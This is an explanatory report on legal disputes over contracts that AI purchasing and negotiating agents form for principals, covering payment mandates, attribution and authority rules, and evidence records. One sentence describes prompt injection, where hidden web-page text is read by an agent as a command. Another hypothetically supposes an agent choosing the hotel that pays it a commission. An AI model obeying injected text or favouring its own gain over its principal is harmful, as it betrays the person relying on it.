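# Resolving disputes over agreements that AI agents made on behalf of people

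## How AI agents make deals, and what people then dispute

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for someone, such as buying goods or negotiating terms. The person or firm it acts for is the principal. When a principal tells an AI agent to book a hotel or restock a warehouse, the agent can search, compare, bargain and pay, and the result may be a contract that no human read before it took effect. If the principal or the other side later objects, someone has to work out whether the deal binds the principal, what the two sides agreed, what their words mean, whether either side can back out, and how any money gets back to its owner. *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, published by the American Arbitration Association (AAA-ICDR) in April 2026, raises the concern that no one may be able to explain clearly what an agent agreed to, on whose authority or under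 what terms.

### The people and companies involved

The AI agent cannot be a party to the dispute. Stern and Greenwood explain in *From Fine Print to Machine Code* that an agent is software without legal personality, so it can neither enter an agreement for itself nor bear liability for one. Any loss must fall on a person or a company, and a deal made by an agent involves more of them than an ordinary sale does.

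The buyer's side includes the principal and the agent provider, the company that supplies the AI agent. Sometimes the agent provider also trained the underlying model, as OpenAI did for its shopping agents. In Stern and Greenwood's example, a small company sells a shopping app that runs on another company's language model, and the principal may have no contract with the model's developer. The counterparty is the shop, airline or supplier on the other side of the deal, and it may have its own AI agent. A payment network such as Visa or Mastercard connects the buyer's bank with the merchant's, and a digital wallet may hold the card details.

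### From an instruction to a contract

ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on November 13, 2026, is a simple version of the process. OpenAI presents it in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) as a way for agents to pay without access to the user's actual card details. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) describes the steps. The user adds a card once. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, and approves with a face or fingerprint scan, which creates a record of what the user authorized. The card network then issues a payment token, and the merchant charges this substitute card number, which has its own security code and expiration date.

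A more detailed public account is AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the specification of a Google-backed protocol for purchases by AI agents. Its central device is the mandate, a signed digital record of what the principal approved. A purchase that the user approves in person goes like this:

1. The agent works out what the user wants, finds a product and assembles an order with the merchant.
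2. The merchant sends back a digitally signed checkout, which fixes the items and the price.
3. The agent drafts two mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment, and passes them to a trusted screen. This screen must run on ordinary code with no language model in it. The user reads the order there and signs.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to whoever holds the card details. That company verifies it and returns a payment credential.
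5. The agent gives the merchant the credential and the purchase mandate. The merchant checks that the mandate matches the checkout it signed, then starts the payment.
6. The merchant and its payment processor issue receipts.

AP2 also has an autonomous mode, in which the user signs a set of constraints in advance and never sees the final order. The agent later signs the order with its own digital key, and the merchant and payment companies check it against the constraints.

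Most of these steps are mechanical. Ordinary code compares signatures and limits, so it will catch a $520 ticket when the limit was $500, but it will pass a poor choice that costs $480. Step 1 requires judgment because a language model must turn a person's loose request into a particular order, and the specification explicitly leaves that step out of its scope.

Agents decide more in a negotiated contract than in a checkout. The merchant's side of a purchase may itself be an AI agent that negotiates the contents of the cart, as AP2's *core concepts* page allows, and between businesses there may be no checkout at all. The buyer gives its agent a target and limits, such as a top price and a quantity, and the agents trade offers until one accepts the other's. In the US, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 of the 50 states have adopted, already covers programs that act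 "without review or action by an individual". Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reads it as allowing two such systems to agree on a quantity and a price and form a valid contract, though whether the contract binds a particular principal also depends on authority, the legal power to commit someone else. A negotiated contract contains sentences, whereas a checkout consists mostly of fixed fields (item, price, date). If the agents wrote the contract, there may be no human who can testify to what those sentences were supposed to mean.

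### How much AI agents buy in late 2026

Buying agents became a mass-market product in 2026. The best known are Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots. Jorn Lambert, Mastercard's head of product, calls the moment "a bit of a turning point" and credits these personal agents for it (Roberts, *AI agents are shopping like never before*, 2026). In May, Visa announced that its testing program for agent payments was live with more than 20 partners in the UK and Europe, with over 85 to follow in Asia Pacific and Latin America (FF News, *Visa Announces Global Expansion of Agentic Ready Program*, 2026). By July, according to a newsletter from the software company TinyFish, agents were completing real purchases from four European merchants with cards from more than 30 banks and other issuers.

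AI agents still place very few orders. Manic (2026), in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*, puts their share of Black Friday orders at about one in 6,150, or 0.016%, on a day when over half of shoppers used AI to help them choose. Larger figures usually measure something other than agents' orders. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI traffic to US retail sites rose 91% from the year before, but that counts visits, most of which do not end in a purchase by an agent.

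People also still approve many of the orders that agents place. Muse accounted for 53% of all AI agent orders, according to figures from the fraud-prevention firm Forter in The Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026). *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that, as of September, Muse presented each purchase to the user for final approval. If it still did so in November, people gave final approval to at least half of agent orders.

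The slow start has several causes. ChatGPT Wallet is open only to US subscribers on OpenAI's Pro plan, and it follows an earlier in-chat checkout that OpenAI shelved. Some sellers also block agents. Amazon stops OpenAI's agents from buying on its platform, according to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026). On November 11 United Airlines banned AI agents from making reservations, citing security risks and possible conflict with federal rules (CBS News, *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*, 2026). United's new terms also let it cancel any booking made by an unauthorized agent, according to *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines* (Cross, 2026). Shoppers are hesitant too. Sataua cites a survey for the payments company ACI Worldwide in which only 7% of US and UK fashion shoppers would let an AI assistant buy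 under preset conditions without their approval.

The companies are nonetheless building for purchases without approval. In September Mastercard released a virtual card that lets an agent buy without checking in each time, within any limits the cardholder sets on spending and retailers. OpenAI expects its users eventually to delegate purchases entirely, within limits on spending, category or time. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, argues that approval of every purchase will not and should not last, because an agent that must ask each time is only a faster checkout button. Wagman is probably right that people will stop approving every purchase, though the survey suggests that this could take a while. Disputes over deals that nobody reviewed beforehand are therefore still uncommon, and much of the published discussion relies on hypothetical examples.

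### What people dispute

In Wagman's hypothetical, a parent asks an agent to plan a family vacation for up to $5,000. The agent books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and it accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that quietly removes the checked bags. Every merchant delivers exactly what the agent ordered. The parent has at least three complaints, and they do not all have the same answer.

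If the parent had named the weekend, the agent exceeded its instruction when it booked the flights. An agent also exceeds its instruction when it buys a $520 ticket under a $500 limit. These disputes are about what the agent was authorized to do, and good records make them easier to resolve, since anyone can compare the order with the limit. However, records do not settle who pays. Mastercard keeps a record, called Verifiable Intent, of what the cardholder authorized. When Sataua asked who would be responsible for an incorrect or unauthorized purchase, the company pointed to that record but did not specify who would bear the loss.

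In the hotel case, by contrast, the agent followed its instructions but missed their purpose, because the parent never mentioned the beach. Wagman calls this "authorized, delivered, and wrong". Existing remedies fit it poorly because they mostly depend on the merchant being at fault, and here the merchant is not. Wagman says the loss could fall on the user who gave a vague instruction, the provider whose model misread it, the merchant whose agent got better terms, the platform that ranked the options, or the company that processed the payment. Wagman adds that no rule currently decides among them. That claim is too strong for disputes between the buyer and the merchant, where contract law offers considerable guidance, but it is fair for disputes between the buyer and the agent provider.

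Other disputes concern the contract itself. A term is ambiguous when it has more than one reasonable meaning. Suppose an agent for a firm in Chicago and an agent for a firm in Tokyo agree on "delivery by Friday", and the goods arrive when it is still Friday in only one of the two cities. Whoever decides the dispute has to choose between the readings. A contract is silent when it doesn't cover what happened, for instance if the supplier's factory floods and the agents never discussed delays. Whoever decides that dispute has to either supply a term the parties never agreed on or refuse to.

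People also dispute ordinary non-performance, where the goods never arrive or arrive broken. In these disputes, it hardly matters that an AI agent placed the order. With OpenAI's wallet, for example, the merchant still handles returns, and the card's usual protections still apply to eligible disputes, such as one over a defective item.

Finally, someone may have deceived the agent. A seller can lie to an AI agent in a product listing, just as it can lie to a person. It can also hide text in a web page that the agent reads as a command, which would not work on a person. AP2 treats any agent that runs on a language model as a potential attacker, and its signatures expose tampering with an order. But a merchant's signature on a checkout proves only that the merchant offered those terms, and the description of the goods may still be false. In Wagman's example of the missing checked bags, the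 parent has a much better complaint if the airline's agent concealed the change than if it disclosed the change and simply bargained hard.

One purchase can fit several of these descriptions, and the parties have reason to dispute which one applies. A buyer who wants to get out of a deal will try to show that the agent exceeded its instructions. The merchant will reply that the agent stayed within them but chose badly.

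### Two invented cases

In the flight case, a traveler tells an AI agent to book a flight under $500, giving the destination and date but saying nothing about connections. The agent buys a nonrefundable ticket for $480 from an online travel site that accepts bookings by agents, and pays with the traveler's card. The itinerary has a one-hour connection at an airport where changing terminals and clearing security again take longer than that, so the traveler cannot make the second flight. The site displayed both flight times correctly. The traveler had set the spending limit in advance, did not see the itinerary before the agent paid, and notices the problem two days later. The agent followed the traveler's instructions but did not achieve their purpose, and the seller is ready to provide the ticket it sold.

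In the supply case, a sauce maker's AI agent and a glass supplier's AI agent negotiate overnight and agree on 10,000 jars a week at $1.20 each, "subject to reasonable adjustment". No employee of either firm wrote that phrase or read it before the contract took effect. The sauce maker pays by bank transfer after each delivery. Some weeks later, its sales fall and it cuts its order by 60%, to 4,000 jars. The supplier replies that a reasonable adjustment is 10% at most, and insists on 9,000. The difference of 5,000 jars is worth $6,000 a week, or $312,000 if the contract runs for a year. The firms mainly disagree over an ambiguous term, since "reasonable" could cover either figure. The contract also omits some points, such as how much notice a change requires.

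### Routes to a remedy

The amount at stake and the method of payment narrow the choice. Few people would hire a lawyer over a $480 ticket, but the traveler paid by card and can ask the bank for a chargeback, the reversal of a card payment under the card network's rules. The sauce maker has no card payment to reverse but has enough at stake to consider arbitration, a private process that ends in a binding decision called an award. Escrow, in which a third party or a program holds the money until the agreement is carried out or the dispute is decided, helps only if the parties arranged it beforehand.

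| Route | Who decides | Can the payment be reversed? |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant refund | The merchant, within its refund policy and consumer law | Yes, if the merchant agrees |
| Chargeback | The buyer's and merchant's banks, then the card network if they disagree | Yes, through the banks |
| Escrow | The person or program that the parties chose in advance | Yes, while the money is in escrow; usually not after its release |
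| Arbitration | An arbitrator, which for some disputes can now be an AI system | Not directly; the award can order repayment, and a court can enforce it |
| Court | A judge, sometimes with a jury | Not directly; the judgment can order repayment |

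## Is the person bound by what the agent agreed?

A person who gives an AI agent a task and a way to pay will usually be bound by the contracts it makes, including contracts the person never saw. The legal analysis has two steps. Attribution links the agent's act to a person, and authority determines whether the act binds that person. Recent statutes deal fairly well with attribution. Most of the hard cases concern authority, because those rules are much older and judges developed them for human representatives.

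### Attribution: whose act was it?

In the United States, the main rule is section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), the model law mentioned earlier. Its term "electronic agent" covers simple order-processing code as well as AI agents. Under Maine's version, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". An electronic agent and a person can also form a contract, for example when someone clicks through an automated checkout. The ordinary law that applies to the contract determines its terms. The overnight jar contract fits the rule for two electronic agents, and so does the $480 ticket if the travel site took the booking automatically.

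Under Section 14 of UETA, a buyer cannot escape a contract merely because no human looked at it, but this doesn't settle whether the buyer is bound. A contract still requires some intention, and according to the official comment, quoted in David Hoffman's *Agentic...Zombies?*, "the requisite intention flows from the programming and use of the machine". Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* points out that UETA applies only if both parties have agreed to deal electronically. Someone who sends an AI agent to an online shop can hardly deny having agreed to that.

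The federal E-SIGN Act, which covers interstate and foreign commerce, stops a party from attacking a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it. This protection applies only where the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", so another rule must first settle attribution. The Act therefore does slightly less than section 14, although Hoffman treats the two as equivalent.

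The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) included a more explicit rule in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template for national legislation, and explains the rule in a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). If the parties agreed on a procedure for attribution, that procedure applies. Otherwise, article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. In unclear cases, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. It does not have to determine what the user was thinking. In the flight case, the rule almost certainly attributes the agent's action to the traveler, even though the agent provider runs the software.

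A company that blames its own software is arguing that what the software did should not be attributed to the company. The best-known attempt at this argument failed, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)*. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt consulted a chatbot on Air Canada's website while booking a flight after a death in the family. According to Hong and Foster, the chatbot advised that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after flying. Moffatt paid the full fare and applied for a partial refund six days later. Air Canada refused because its published policy did not allow applications after travel. Business Law Today reports that the airline admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words", but argued that the correct information was elsewhere on its website and that it was not liable for the chatbot's answers.

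In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found for Moffatt. It awarded $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, because Air Canada owed chatbot users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate (Thompson (2024), *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal replied that this "in effect" made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, so the well-known "separate legal entity" defence was partly the tribunal's own description of the airline's argument (quoted in Low (2024), *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). The tribunal rejected the idea because the chatbot was just a part of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything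 there. Comparing the chatbot to an employee would not have helped the airline either, since employers generally answer for what their staff tell customers.

Sookman (2024) calls *Moffatt v. Air Canada* an incremental development from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The decision is a modest precedent for AI agents that buy things, because other courts do not have to follow a small-claims tribunal and Moffatt had relied on incorrect information, not on a contract that the chatbot made. Still, a principal should not expect to get out of a deal by saying that the software acted for itself.

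### Why attribution does not settle authority

Attribution establishes only where an order came from. If an office assistant orders a $40,000 copier on the firm's account, the firm can accept that the order came from its assistant and still argue that the assistant had no power to place it. In its guide, UNCITRAL separates attribution from liability and adds that article 7 does not displace the law of agency, which governs when one person can commit another. UETA likewise leaves the effect of an attributed record to the circumstances and to other law.

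Agency law does not fit software neatly. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US case law by the American Law Institute, defines agency as a relationship between persons and treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. On a strict reading, an AI agent cannot have authority, and the person using it would be bound by whatever it agreed, subject to the rules on mistake. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, also argue against applying agency law directly to software. They would use it to identify harms and prevent many of them through engineering, such as limits in the interfaces through which programs send requests to one another. Another option is to treat the agent provider as the legal agent, since a company is a legal person, as Stern and Greenwood do in one of their examples.

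Courts will probably use the tests for human agents to judge AI agents, because contract law has few other tools for deciding how much authority a person delegated. In *Contracting By Agent*, Patel (2026) expects judges to apply ordinary doctrines of notice, agency and reasonableness to the technology.

*Actual authority* comes from the instruction. A human agent has it if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal said or did, that the principal wants the act done. A court cannot easily examine what an AI agent believed, if it believed anything. A workable test is what a reasonable person would have understood from the same instruction. For example, an agent with a $500 limit has no actual authority to buy a $520 ticket.

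An agent has *apparent authority* if the counterparty reasonably believes that it is authorized and that belief comes from something the principal said or did. The agent's own assurances are not enough. A traveler who links a card to an AI agent and lets it book in the traveler's name gives sellers good reason to believe that its orders are genuine. Because sellers cannot see the traveler's private $500 limit, the $520 ticket would probably bind the traveler, even though the agent broke its instruction.

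A signed mandate could reverse that result. In AP2's autonomous mode, the merchant checks the agent's order against limits the user signed in advance. A merchant that receives a $500 limit and charges $520 cannot reasonably believe the user approved the price.

A principal *ratifies* an unauthorized contract by accepting it after it is made, in words or through conduct such as keeping the goods. The principal must know the important facts and accept the whole deal. In the supply case, the sauce maker's staff took deliveries and paid for them for weeks. Even if its AI agent had no authority to agree to 10,000 jars a week, the company has very likely ratified the contract, including the phrase "subject to reasonable adjustment". The staff could reply that they had never read the phrase. Hoffman, writing about a buying agent that makes thousands of purchases in a weekend, warns that this defence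 is open to the charge of willful blindness. The charge is stronger in the supply case because there was only one contract, and anyone in the office could have opened it.

A person may also be bound by staying silent. Stern and Greenwood say that a customer who has a chance to correct an agent's error and chooses not to has arguably adopted the transaction.

### How to read an instruction

People give AI agents short instructions, so a lot depends on how a court interprets what they leave unsaid. Under the Restatement, an agent must follow any meaning that it knows the principal intended. If it knows of none, it must interpret the words as a reasonable person in its position would in context, including the facts it has notice of and its duty to act in the principal's interest. Stern and Greenwood imagine an AI agent that books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer who needs to attend a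 conference in Paris, Texas. "Book me a trip to Paris" could mean either city, but a reasonable assistant with access to the customer's calendar would know which one the customer meant.

An agent's duty to the principal rules out some readings of an instruction that its words alone would allow. For instance, an agent may not pick the hotel that pays it the best commission just because the instruction did not forbid it. Desai and Riedl find that computer science's theory of agents lacks these duties of loyalty, and they propose adding them to the ways developers align models with users.

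In the flight case, the traveler gave the agent a destination, a date and a price limit. The seller has a reasonable argument that the $480 ticket fell within those instructions. The agent met every condition, and a traveler who leaves the other details open has delegated them to the agent. Cheap fares are often nonrefundable and often involve a connection. If a poor choice made an order unauthorized, no seller could safely accept orders from AI agents.

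The traveler can answer that "book a flight" to a city means a flight that gets there. A competent travel agent would not book a connection nobody could make, however cheap it was, and would check how long it takes to change terminals. An AI agent can look this up in seconds. The agent had discretion to book a 6 a.m. departure or a middle seat, even if that disappointed the traveler, but not a ticket that couldn't get the traveler to the city.

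The traveler has the better argument on actual authority, provided that the connection was impossible and not just tight. The seller may still be able to rely on apparent authority, because the site accepted bookings by agents, the traveler had supplied the card, and the order looked like any other. The traveler's best reply is that a travel site should know about connection times too, so it could not reasonably have thought anyone wanted this itinerary. That reply is stronger if the site combined the two flights itself than if it passed on an itinerary the airline was already selling.

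The traveler should also object as soon as they notice the problem, since taking the first flight would look like ratification. Even if they object promptly, the ticket probably still binds them under contract law, although card networks use their own definition of an unauthorized payment. The traveler may have a claim against the agent provider, and the lack of actual authority matters again there because the provider's software did something the traveler had not asked for. UNCITRAL's model law leaves such claims to other law.

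### Europe's proposed protection for consumers

The European Law Institute, an independent nonprofit that drafts proposals for lawmakers, would put less of this risk on consumers. In 2025, its members approved model rules on "digital assistants", including AI agents that shop for consumers. Its *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) summarizes the main rules. Under article 6, suppliers must let consumers confirm a contract, object to it, or opt out entirely. Article 22 limits how far an assistant's actions count as the consumer's when the assistant deviates from reasonable expectations.

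Article 22 differs from the UNCITRAL approach, which attributes even unexpected actions to the user, with only a narrow, optional exception. Under article 22, the traveler could argue that the booking should not count as the traveler's act because anyone would expect a usable itinerary. The seller might then lose the sale despite having done nothing unusual. Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, raised this concern about fairness to traders at the European Law Institute's webinar. Tang also questioned whether calling digital assistants tools makes the rules different from agency law. The doubt seems justified, since a limit based on the consumer's reasonable expectations works much like a limit on actual authority. Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, praised the project but cautioned that some provisions may go too far and hold back innovation. The rules have no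 legal force unless lawmakers adopt them.

Businesses can write their own rules into a contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft of standard terms that the institute is developing with UNCITRAL. Under these terms, the parties promise not to challenge a deal solely because no human supervised the software. They can also define an "unexpected outcome" by the limits in their contract, by what the parties could reasonably expect, or by the settings that each user gave its own system. For the jar companies, limits in the contract would have been the safest choice, because neither firm can see the other's settings.

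### Should anyone enforce a deal between two machines?

All of these rules assume that a contract between machines is worth enforcing. James Toomey, who teaches contract law at the University of Iowa, disputes this for at least some such contracts. His *Zombies, AI, and the “Objective” Theory of Contracts* (2026) attacks the idea that contracts depend only on outward signs of agreement. Law students usually learn this objective theory from *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case in which the court enforced the signed sale of a farm although the seller later said he had been joking.

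As Hoffman lays it out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. On a strong objective theory, a contract exists whenever the parties' words would look like an agreement to a reasonable observer. Their thoughts do not matter.
2. Two language models can produce such words. One offers 1,000 widgets for $1,000 and the other accepts.
3. The theory therefore requires courts to enforce the exchange, even if it has no connection to what any person wanted.
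4. The words may not mean anything, however, because words communicate only if they have some intentional source. A sentence that clouds happened to form in the sky would not be a message from anyone.
5. Even if the words have a literal meaning, the usual reasons for enforcing contracts, such as autonomy and reliance, all concern the mental states of persons. Toomey holds that language models have no such states.
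6. There is then no reason to enforce the exchange, and a theory that requires enforcement must be wrong.

On the view Toomey prefers, courts still look at words and conduct, because these are good evidence of what people really agreed and because people have reason to lie about it later. Zehmer lost because the court could not trust his convenient claim that he had been joking. Cohen's *The Objective Theories of Contract and the Role of Fault* distinguishes four theories that lawyers call objective, including one about evidence and one about manifested words and conduct. In those terms, Toomey accepts the evidentiary theory but rejects the theory of manifested words and conduct as a complete account of contract.

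Under Toomey's view, a contract can still bind a principal who never saw the terms. Two people can agree in advance to accept whatever a program produces, and a court then enforces their agreement. The jar companies would be bound if they had signed such a framework contract. If each had only switched on its own AI agent, it would be much less clear whether they were bound.

Hoffman agrees with much of the theory but thinks the widget example is too easy. Real AI agents act for people and companies, who typically authorized the agent but not the particular transaction. Section 14 of UETA already covers these deals. Toomey calls the section's attribution of intent a fiction that needs its own justification. That is a fair reply, since we can predict from a statute what courts will do without showing that they should do it. Hoffman answers that the fiction is useful because it identifies the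 human responsible for an automated transaction.

Hoffman's point about reliance is more damaging because it uses a reason that Toomey accepts. When a supplier ships widgets, people there have counted on the deal, whatever the software lacks. The point is weaker in the first few hours after the agreement. If the sauce maker cancels at 8 a.m., before anyone at the glass company has read the contract or made a jar, nobody has relied on it yet.

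The remaining objection is that people could deny agreements strategically. Hoffman argues that if "my agent did it, not me" were a good defence, companies would deploy agents more aggressively and disclaim more of what the agents do. A buyer could keep the good deals and disown the bad ones. Toomey could reply that courts already know how to disbelieve a convenient denial, but that works when someone is lying about what they intended, as Zehmer may have been. A principal who never saw the terms can truthfully deny having agreed to them. On Hoffman's view, such a principal is usually bound and must rely on the limits of apparent authority and ratification to escape the agreement.

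Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, reach a similar result from the objective theory itself. They argue that the law has always used intent to allocate responsibility rather than to describe someone's inner state, and that courts have long attributed intent to corporations, which have no minds. In their view, the decision to deploy an automated system for transactions supplies the intent and binds the principal, even if nobody read the terms. Their argument does not depend on AI systems being conscious or having legal personality.

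Hoffman, in *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents*, replies that even *Lucy v. Zehmer* has a subjective limit, since the person trying to enforce the deal must have believed it was serious. Hoffman also separates whether a party is bound from what it is bound to. The second point matters more in the supply case, because the decision to deploy an AI agent may explain why the sauce maker has a contract but does not determine whether a 60% cut is a "reasonable adjustment".

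A principal who is bound can still object to a particular term. Courts usually enforce standard online terms because the buyer had a chance to read them, and Patel argues that this reasoning weakens when the buyer never visited the page. That makes it easier to claim that a term is unconscionable, which roughly means that both the way it was agreed and its content are too unfair to enforce. Patel does not expect courts to reject standard terms in general, and a merchant can fairly reply that the buyer chose to send software instead of looking. The traveler would probably lose a challenge to the word "nonrefundable," because cheap tickets often carry that condition. A shopper would have a better case if their agent bought a replacement household product on terms that turned the purchase into a recurring subscription.

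## Proving what was instructed and what was agreed

The arguments about the flight and the jars depend on facts that someone has to prove, such as what the traveler typed and what the two companies' agents wrote to each other. Software keeps more records than people do, so these facts should be easier to prove than what two buyers said on the phone. "The agent's log" can refer to two kinds of record. Hoffman uses the term *provenance record* for what the principal told the agent, what the agent had authority to do, which tools it used and what it committed to, with times and signatures. A *fidelity record* would be a trustworthy account of why the agent did those things. Hoffman thinks the industry is making good progress toward reliable provenance records, but doubts that fidelity records exist for most of today's models.

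Provenance is enough to settle a dispute over a $520 ticket bought under a $500 limit. Reasons also matter when a legal rule depends on what someone knew or intended. Hoffman's examples include good faith, which requires honesty, and mistake, which can depend on what a party knew when it made the contract.

### What a signed mandate records

AP2's mandates are the most detailed public example of a provenance record. The autonomous mode uses "open" mandates for the user's limits and "closed" ones for the agent's final order, with separate mandates for the checkout and the payment. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes a worked example, the purchase of some sneakers:

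1. The agent drafts two open mandates. The checkout mandate allows one pair of gold sneakers in women's size 9 from one named shop, and the payment mandate allows up to $200 to that shop. Both contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them, and both expire after an hour.
2. A trusted screen shows the drafts to the user. Once the user approves them, the software behind the screen signs them.
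3. The shop sends the agent a signed checkout for $199, with standard shipping and 30-day returns.
4. The agent signs the two closed mandates with its own key. Each contains a hash of the checkout, which is a short fingerprint calculated from the file. If anyone changes a single character of the file, the hash no longer matches.
5. The shop and the payment companies compare the closed mandates with the limits in the open ones. If they find a type of limit that their software does not recognize, the check fails, and they can send the order back for the user to approve in person.
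6. The shop and its payment processor return signed receipts, which contain hashes of the mandates they accepted or rejected.

| Record | Who signs it | What it helps to prove | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout mandate | The user's key or the agent provider's | Which items and shops the user allowed | The conversation behind it |
| Open payment mandate | The user's key or the agent provider's | The spending limit and who could receive the money | Whether a purchase within the limit made sense |
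| Closed checkout mandate | The agent, with the shop's signed checkout inside | The exact order the agent accepted | Why the agent chose it, and whether the product description was true |
| Closed payment mandate | The agent | The amount, the payee and the card | The items, except through the hash |
| Receipts | The shop and the payment processor | That they accepted or rejected the mandates, and when | Whether the goods arrived |

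Merchants have a financial reason to want these records. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* explains that they may have to absorb the loss if they cannot show that the cardholder authorized a payment. In a dispute, someone recalculates the hashes and checks that the mandates, the checkout and the receipts are consistent with each other. Consistent records are strong evidence of what the user approved and what each company saw.

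The evidence is only useful if somebody kept it. The shop has the checkout mandate, the payment companies have the payment mandate, and the agent may have both. AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone must store them or how a user can retrieve them. A printout is not enough, because the hashes only match the original encoded files.

A larger problem is that the agent writes the mandates. In the autonomous mode, it must repeat back its interpretation of the user's request for the user to approve, so the user's own words may not appear in the signed record. In the flight case, the traveler's best argument is that "book a flight" means a flight that gets there. A mandate with only a price limit and a list of acceptable tickets would omit the instruction this argument relies on. AP2 also has no standard limit for connection times, although developers can define new limits.

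The signature may not be the user's either. In one version of AP2, which the sneaker example uses, the agent provider signs for the user, and merchants trust it to have obtained consent first. That is probably good enough for a dispute between the buyer and the shop. But if the traveler sues the agent provider, the main evidence of what the traveler approved is a record the provider itself wrote and signed. The alternative is for the user's wallet to sign with a credential from an outside issuer, such as a bank.

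### Mastercard's and American Express's records

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a draft specification, uses a key on the user's own device and up to three signed layers. In the first, a credential provider links the user's identity and card to that key. The user then signs the second, which contains either a final order or a set of limits that can last up to 30 days. If the user set only limits, the agent signs a third layer with the final order, which is valid for about five minutes.

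Software can check the amount, the payee and the merchant against the user's limits. Product name, brand, color and size are included only as information, so an agent that buys blue shoes instead of red ones might pass the automatic checks, though the record would help the user prove the error afterwards. Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, writes that the audit trail will let everyone resolve disputes "quickly and fairly". That is plausible when an agent overspends but less so when it makes a poor choice, and the draft leaves dispute resolution out of scope.

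AP2 and Verifiable Intent may eventually become parts of one standard. Google and Mastercard have contributed them to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards. Its chief technology officer, Nishant Kaushik, describes AP2 as the way companies communicate what a user consented to, and Verifiable Intent as the evidence of that consent.

American Express will protect eligible cardholders when a registered agent's purchase deviates from the intent that the cardholder authenticated, provided the agent sent American Express that intent, according to the company's *The next generation of commerce*. It may refuse a claim if the intent was subjective or impossible to verify, such as "best" or "really nice". This is understandable, since no one can check whether a hotel is really nice, but people will give agents a lot of instructions like that. The traveler's instruction,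 "under $500", is easy to verify, but the agent complied with it. An instruction to leave at least two hours between flights would have given the traveler a much better claim.

### Fixing the terms that applied

These records mostly concern the buyer's permission. The seller's terms are often a long document on a website that the seller can change the day after the sale. The American Arbitration Association's *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce* lists four questions that a trustworthy system should answer: who is behind an action, whom they act for, what they agreed to, and what authority they had. Mandates partly answer the questions about authority. The Legal Context Protocol, an open standard that the association launched in June 2026 with the blockchain company Integra Ledger, deals with what the parties agreed to.

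The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes a way to prove which terms an agent accepted. Before committing, the agent downloads the seller's terms and checks them against the hash that the seller quoted. The hash goes into the payment record, and each side keeps its own copy of the terms. If they disagree later, either side can recalculate the hash from its copy and show which version applied, without trusting the other side's files. In the association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*, its president, Bridget McCormack, says hashing documents also matters because AI has made it easy to forge convincing ones, and almost every dispute depends on a document.

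The protocol's draft from before the launch asks for much less than this. Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard* has one required field, a link to the terms at a predictable web address. Legal Context Protocol's *Examples* describes four levels:

- Level 1 is the link alone.
- Level 2 adds the hash.
- Level 3 requires the other side to sign the terms.
- Level 4 adds details such as how and where the parties will resolve disputes.

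Under that draft, a seller can comply at level 1 and still leave the buyer with no proof of the terms. The draft also treats going ahead with a purchase, after finding the terms, as consent to them. Courts will have to decide whether it is, because a technical standard cannot settle that, and Patel's doubts about terms that the buyer never saw apply here too. The association is more careful about what the protocol can do. It says that the protocol makes an agreement provable but not enforceable, and that it does not solve model mistakes or questions about an agent's authority.

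### Which document is the contract?

A hash can prove that a document existed without proving that it is part of the contract. Suppose the glass supplier's published terms require payment within 10 days. During the overnight negotiation, its agent sends a message agreeing to 30 days. The final order gives the price and quantity and states that the supplier's standard terms apply. The sauce maker had privately instructed its agent to accept nothing under 20 days.

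The private instruction is the easiest to deal with because the supplier never saw it. It is therefore not a term of the contract, although it could matter if the sauce maker disputes its agent's authority. On whether the payment period is 10 days or 30, the sauce maker has the better argument, because courts generally give more weight to negotiated terms than to standard ones. The draft Legal Context Protocol takes a similar approach. Under its guidance on private terms, a seller can send a document for one transaction, and the link to that document then overrides the published link. But here the supplier's agent agreed to the change in a message and never put it in a new document, so the hash would accurately identify terms with the wrong payment period.

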